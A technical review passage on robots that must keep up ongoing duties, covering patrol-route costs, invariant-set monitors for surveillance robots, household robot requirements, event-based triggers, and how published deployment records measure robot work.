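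They write the mission as φ ∧ GF π, where φ can be any temporal logic formula and π is the event whose gaps matter, here an upload. If T(i) is the time of the i-th upload, the cost of a route is

C = lim sup (T(i+1) − T(i)) as i → ∞.

Smith and colleagues judge a route by the longest gap that keeps recurring, so a slow start doesn't count. They prove that at least one of the best routes consists of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. A program can therefore find such a route by searching a finite graph for the best loop.

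The cost covers only one kind of event. Suppose three rooms lie along a corridor, five minutes apart, and π is a visit to the middle room. A robot that alternates between the two end rooms passes the middle one every 10 minutes and reaches each end room every 20. A robot that goes to the first room ten times for every visit to the third also passes the middle room every 10 minutes, so its route has the same cost, but it reaches the third room only every 110 minutes.

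### When an inspection expires

Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, give every area a limit of its own. Each area has a number z for how uncertain the robot is about it, and at each step

z_(k+1) = γ · z_k,

where γ is below 1 while the robot watches the area and above 1 otherwise. The duty is to keep every z at or below its limit.

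In their running example, there are two areas, a step lasts one second and the limit is 4. Watching an area multiplies its uncertainty by 0.65 to 0.80 per step, and leaving it unwatched multiplies it by 1.05 to 1.15. Nenchev and Sotiriadis calculate with the worst values, 0.80 and 1.15. If the robot leaves an area at uncertainty 1, this is what happens:

| Steps since the robot left | Uncertainty at 5% growth | Uncertainty at 15% growth |
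|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 2.31 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 4.05 |

At 15% growth, the area's uncertainty passes the limit on the tenth step, and the area no longer counts as inspected. At 5% growth, this would not happen until the 29th step, but a robot that has to allow for the worst case must return before the tenth. If it returns after nine steps, it must watch the area for six steps to bring the uncertainty below 1 again.

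The same numbers limit how many areas one robot can look after if it can watch only one at a time. To keep an area's uncertainty bounded at the worst rates, the robot has to spend at least 38.5% of its time watching that area. Two areas take up at least 77%, which leaves at most 23% for travel. Three would take up about 116%, so no patrol route could maintain all three, even if the robot moved instantly.

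### Whether the duty can still be kept up

Nenchev and Sotiriadis treat the robot's navigation software as a black box and run a separate monitor beside it. At each step, the monitor receives the robot's position and the uncertainty of each area. It checks whether they lie in a controlled invariant set, which a program has computed in advance. A simpler alarm would go off only when an area reaches its limit. Here is how the two would differ for a single area with a limit of 4:

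| Uncertainty now | Steps before the robot can watch the area | Highest uncertainty on the way | Simple alarm now | Set-based monitor now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.52 | Silent | Healthy |
| 3 | 2 | 3.97 | Silent | Healthy |
| 3 | 3 | 4.56 | Silent | Alert |

In the last row, the area is still within its limit, but the robot can no longer get there in time. The monitor therefore checks whether the duty can still be kept up, rather than whether it is finished. Unlike a completion check, it has no verdict that ends the work. "Healthy" means only that the robot hasn't yet fallen too far behind, and the monitor has to check again one step later.

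Computing one set for all the areas together is slow. For the two-area example, it took 3,319 seconds and produced a set of 610 pieces. Computing a separate set for each area took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds, and those sets had 12 and 18 pieces. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore compute a set for each area and require the robot to be inside all of them. This check takes 0.03 milliseconds per step, compared with 1 millisecond for the combined set.

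Nenchev and Sotiriadis prove that the separate sets give the same result as the combined one, but the proof depends on an unusual definition. An ordinary controlled invariant set requires only that at least one way of moving keeps the robot inside it, whereas they require this of every permitted movement. Taken literally, that is too strict, because a robot is permitted to stay away from an area forever, and any uncertainty above zero would then eventually exceed the limit. The monitor in their experiment must have used larger sets, or it would have raised an alert from the start.

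With the ordinary definition, the separate checks can both pass even when the robot can't carry out the whole duty. Suppose the robot is halfway between the two areas and both are at uncertainty 3. It can reach either one in two steps, by which time that area's uncertainty is 3.97, so each area passes its own check. But while the robot watches one, the other reaches 4.56 on the third step. An alert from a separate check would still be correct, since a robot that can't keep up with one area can't keep up with both.

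### The labyrinth robot

In the laboratory test, a four-wheeled robot weighing 5 kg surveyed a labyrinth that Nenchev and Sotiriadis had divided into ten parts. Its patrol program sends it to the most uncertain part and keeps it there until the uncertainty falls below a target. Computing the set for each part took between 111 and 154 seconds, and computing a combined set for all ten was infeasible.

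In one test, a patrolling robot loitered in some parts of its area and neglected two others, whose uncertainty kept growing. The monitor correctly identified the two neglected parts and raised alerts before either reached the uncertainty limit of 10. The simple alarm could go off only at the limit. There were no false alerts, and three trials per configuration gave similar results.

This run is good evidence that the monitor can detect a stalled patrol early, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because it lasted only minutes and the patrol was in fact failing. A shop owner would want to know how often the monitor interrupts a healthy patrol in a month.

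The experiment also didn't test whether the robot's old information was wrong. Nenchev and Sotiriadis put small objects in the labyrinth during the run. When the robot returned to a part of the labyrinth, new objects could slow the fall in uncertainty. But between visits, uncertainty grew at a fixed rate, whether or not anything had changed.

Information can instead expire when something happens that might have made it wrong. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for simulated household robots that marks each remembered fact as fresh, stale, uncertain or contradicted. If the robot has seen a laptop on the table and someone then enters the room while the robot is elsewhere, the system can mark the laptop's position as uncertain. A fact that the robot observed directly stays fresh as long as the system has no record of an event that could have changed it.

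The two methods fail in different circumstances. A robot with an expiry clock keeps checking the counter even when the house is empty. A robot that uses events can rely on a week-old observation of the counter because it failed to detect a visit from guests. A kitchen robot could use both methods, with a long expiry time as a safeguard against missed events.

### Five requirements for a household

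A household robot has to keep more than its information up to date. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, set out five requirements for a robot that operates continuously in a home, within conditions that its makers have stated:

1. **Continuous service.** The robot accepts new goals at any time, including goals that interrupt or revise earlier ones, without a routine reset in between.
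2. **Persistent state.** It retains useful knowledge from one task to the next, such as where things are, what people prefer and which work is unfinished, but doesn't keep everything forever.
3. **Monitoring and recovery.** It checks the effects of its actions and notices when it is stuck or the home has changed. It then looks again, backtracks or replans, and people have to rescue it only in exceptional cases.
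4. **Limited resources.** It stays within budgets for computing, memory, response time and energy, and it recharges itself.
5. **Safe adaptation.** It adjusts to people and their changing routines, stops when it can't resolve a situation safely, and asks for help selectively.

A robot could meet all five and still leave the counter cluttered for most of the day, because none of them limits how long a condition may stay false. They describe what a robot needs to stay in service. The owner would still have to specify the duty and its deadlines.

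Zhou and colleagues had general-purpose AI models steer through simulated buildings, and the best reached the right place in about 83% of trials on one benchmark. But each trial began with a new session and no memory of the previous one. They acknowledge that "Our experiments remain episodic" and that a high success rate in such trials doesn't show that a robot can operate without resets.

The 31 trials with a real four-legged robot, which were also separate episodes, show why the second and third requirements are difficult. In one trial, the model had to turn right after passing two pillars, but it lost count between camera views and turned after the third. In another, it requested a turn of about 90 degrees, but the robot turned only about 11. The software reported the requested turn rather than the actual one, so the robot walked in the wrong direction until someone stopped it.

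### Starting again after the first success

A robot on duty also needs a trigger to resume work after a quiet period. The closest real-robot case to "keep the counter clear" is a desk-cleaning demonstration in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The system, Thea, lets a general-purpose model operate a robot through software tools. One tool waits until a described situation occurs and then returns control to the model.

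Here the situation was "workstation unoccupied and objects on desk". When the user left, the tool reported it, and the model loaded a set of rules about what it may throw away. It classified an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish and left a laptop and its charging power bank alone. It then notified the user, dropped the bottle in a bin, checked the result and reported the bottle discarded. The log ends with that report, after 14 turns.

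The robot doesn't restart the waiting tool in the log, so it might not respond to a second bottle an hour later. If it restarted the tool with the same condition, the condition would be true immediately, because the laptop is still on the desk and the user is still away. The robot would then go back to inspect a desk it had just tidied. To avoid this, the robot would need a narrower condition, such as "there is rubbish on the desk", or a record of the objects it had already decided to leave.

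Repeated checking would also catch some mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested the program that judges Thea's actions. They used 90 moments from robot runs, with equal numbers of successful, failed and unfinished actions. The program classified every success correctly, but it misclassified 6.7% of the failures and 13.3% of the unfinished actions as successes. If such an error left a bottle on the desk, a later check could still find it.

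*Learning to Live* (2026) describes *RoboBeats*, part of the robot company AgiBot's LIFE system, as a small model that screens about one camera image per second, both during tasks and between them. The model scores each condition from 0 to 1. By default, a condition becomes active when its score reaches 0.5 and inactive again when the score falls to 0.3. Between those values, it keeps its previous status.

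Suppose the scores for "there is a cup on the counter" are 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.2, where the dip to 0.45 is perhaps due to someone's arm briefly hiding the cup. With a single threshold of 0.5, the robot would register two arrivals, but with two thresholds it would register one. However, a cup that has gone may remain active for a while if the score falls only to 0.4.

The test of the whole LIFE system replayed 24 hours of video that a real robot had recorded. The system built a memory from the video and answered everyday questions about what had happened. This tests whether it can handle a long stream of observations, but it doesn't test upkeep, because the system can't act on what it sees in a recording, for example by putting away a cup.

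A robot that watches for trouble can also intervene when it shouldn't. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home in which AI models coordinate a robot with household devices, wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones. One model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have, so making every robot less likely to intervene would not be the right fix.

### What deployment records count

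Public records of working robots mostly count completed jobs. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the robot maker Figure AI reports that its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not been in before. The company ran this evaluation itself and counted a trial as a failure if someone had to intervene for safety. The result measures how well the robots do a chore in an unfamiliar home, but not what happens to the room afterwards.

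*Habilis-β* (2026) comes closer to continuous work by testing a robot on the same task repeatedly for an hour, with people resetting the surroundings only when necessary. If a round exceeds its time limit or an operator has to stop the robot, the testers record an intervention and the test continues. The longer test reveals problems that a single trial would miss, such as small errors that accumulate until the robot gets stuck. But the robot is still pursuing a series of achievement goals, because it starts each round when the previous one ends rather than in response to a change in the world.

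*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a public test in Munich in which a cleaning robot collected litter in front of the Glyptothek museum. In the first experiment, most of the litter it missed lay in places it bypassed to avoid people. In the second, without such disturbances, it collected everything the testers had put out. The comparison shows how much people can affect a cleaning robot, but the test measured how much litter the robot collected, not how clean it kept the area. A robot that picks up each paper cup within five minutes and one that collects them all at closing time would both score 100%.

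People also do much of the work of keeping robots in service. 1X provides remote supervision of its humanoid robot NEO for chores that the robot can't yet do alone. Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco for $30 an hour. Their jobs include wiping kitchen counters (Broderick, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*, 2026). A person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI (ABC7 San Francisco, *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home*, 2026), so a clean counter is not evidence that the robot can judge when to stop or start again.

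In a workplace trial of a coffee-making robot, the coffee machine broke down in the second week, and a member of the research team had to repair it. Staff could handle smaller faults with a reset button, once they knew about it. The original startup instructions omitted a step. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) concludes that monitoring and support should be part of the system's design. A count of coffees served would leave out the work of repair and support.

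A robot can also keep moving after its task has broken down. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes a 2019 deployment of two small humanoid robots at a university help desk. A rare software fault froze the conversation but left a robot's arms moving until someone reset it. A helper was usually nearby, but once a robot went unsupervised for several hours, and a helper found it frozen with its joints overheating. The helper let it cool, restarted it and put it back to work without fixing the fault, because taking it out of service would have cost more.

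The point where one job ends and the next begins isn't always obvious. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee robot that was built around individual orders and then put in a public place. Customers returned, groups changed and orders followed one another directly. The paper concludes that such a robot has to work out when an interaction begins and ends, and whether its record matches what is happening. A kitchen robot has a similar problem if two people clear their plates together and one comes back for another glass.

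For robots in aged care, *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, lost network connections, clock errors and the time taken to recover from a failure. This would show how often the robot was unavailable, but checking whether the residents' table was clear would require a separate log of the table.

None of these deployments measured how long a real surface stayed clear while a robot was responsible for it. Operators in shops, hospitals or industrial inspection may have such records, but the published records here are counts of tasks, rounds, litter or interventions. Even Yoo and colleagues, whose simulated household tests included the instruction "The mug should always be on the coffeetable", didn't report what share of the time the mug was on the table.

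The measurement wouldn't be difficult, since a fixed camera could record the counter while the robot logged its own actions and any human help.
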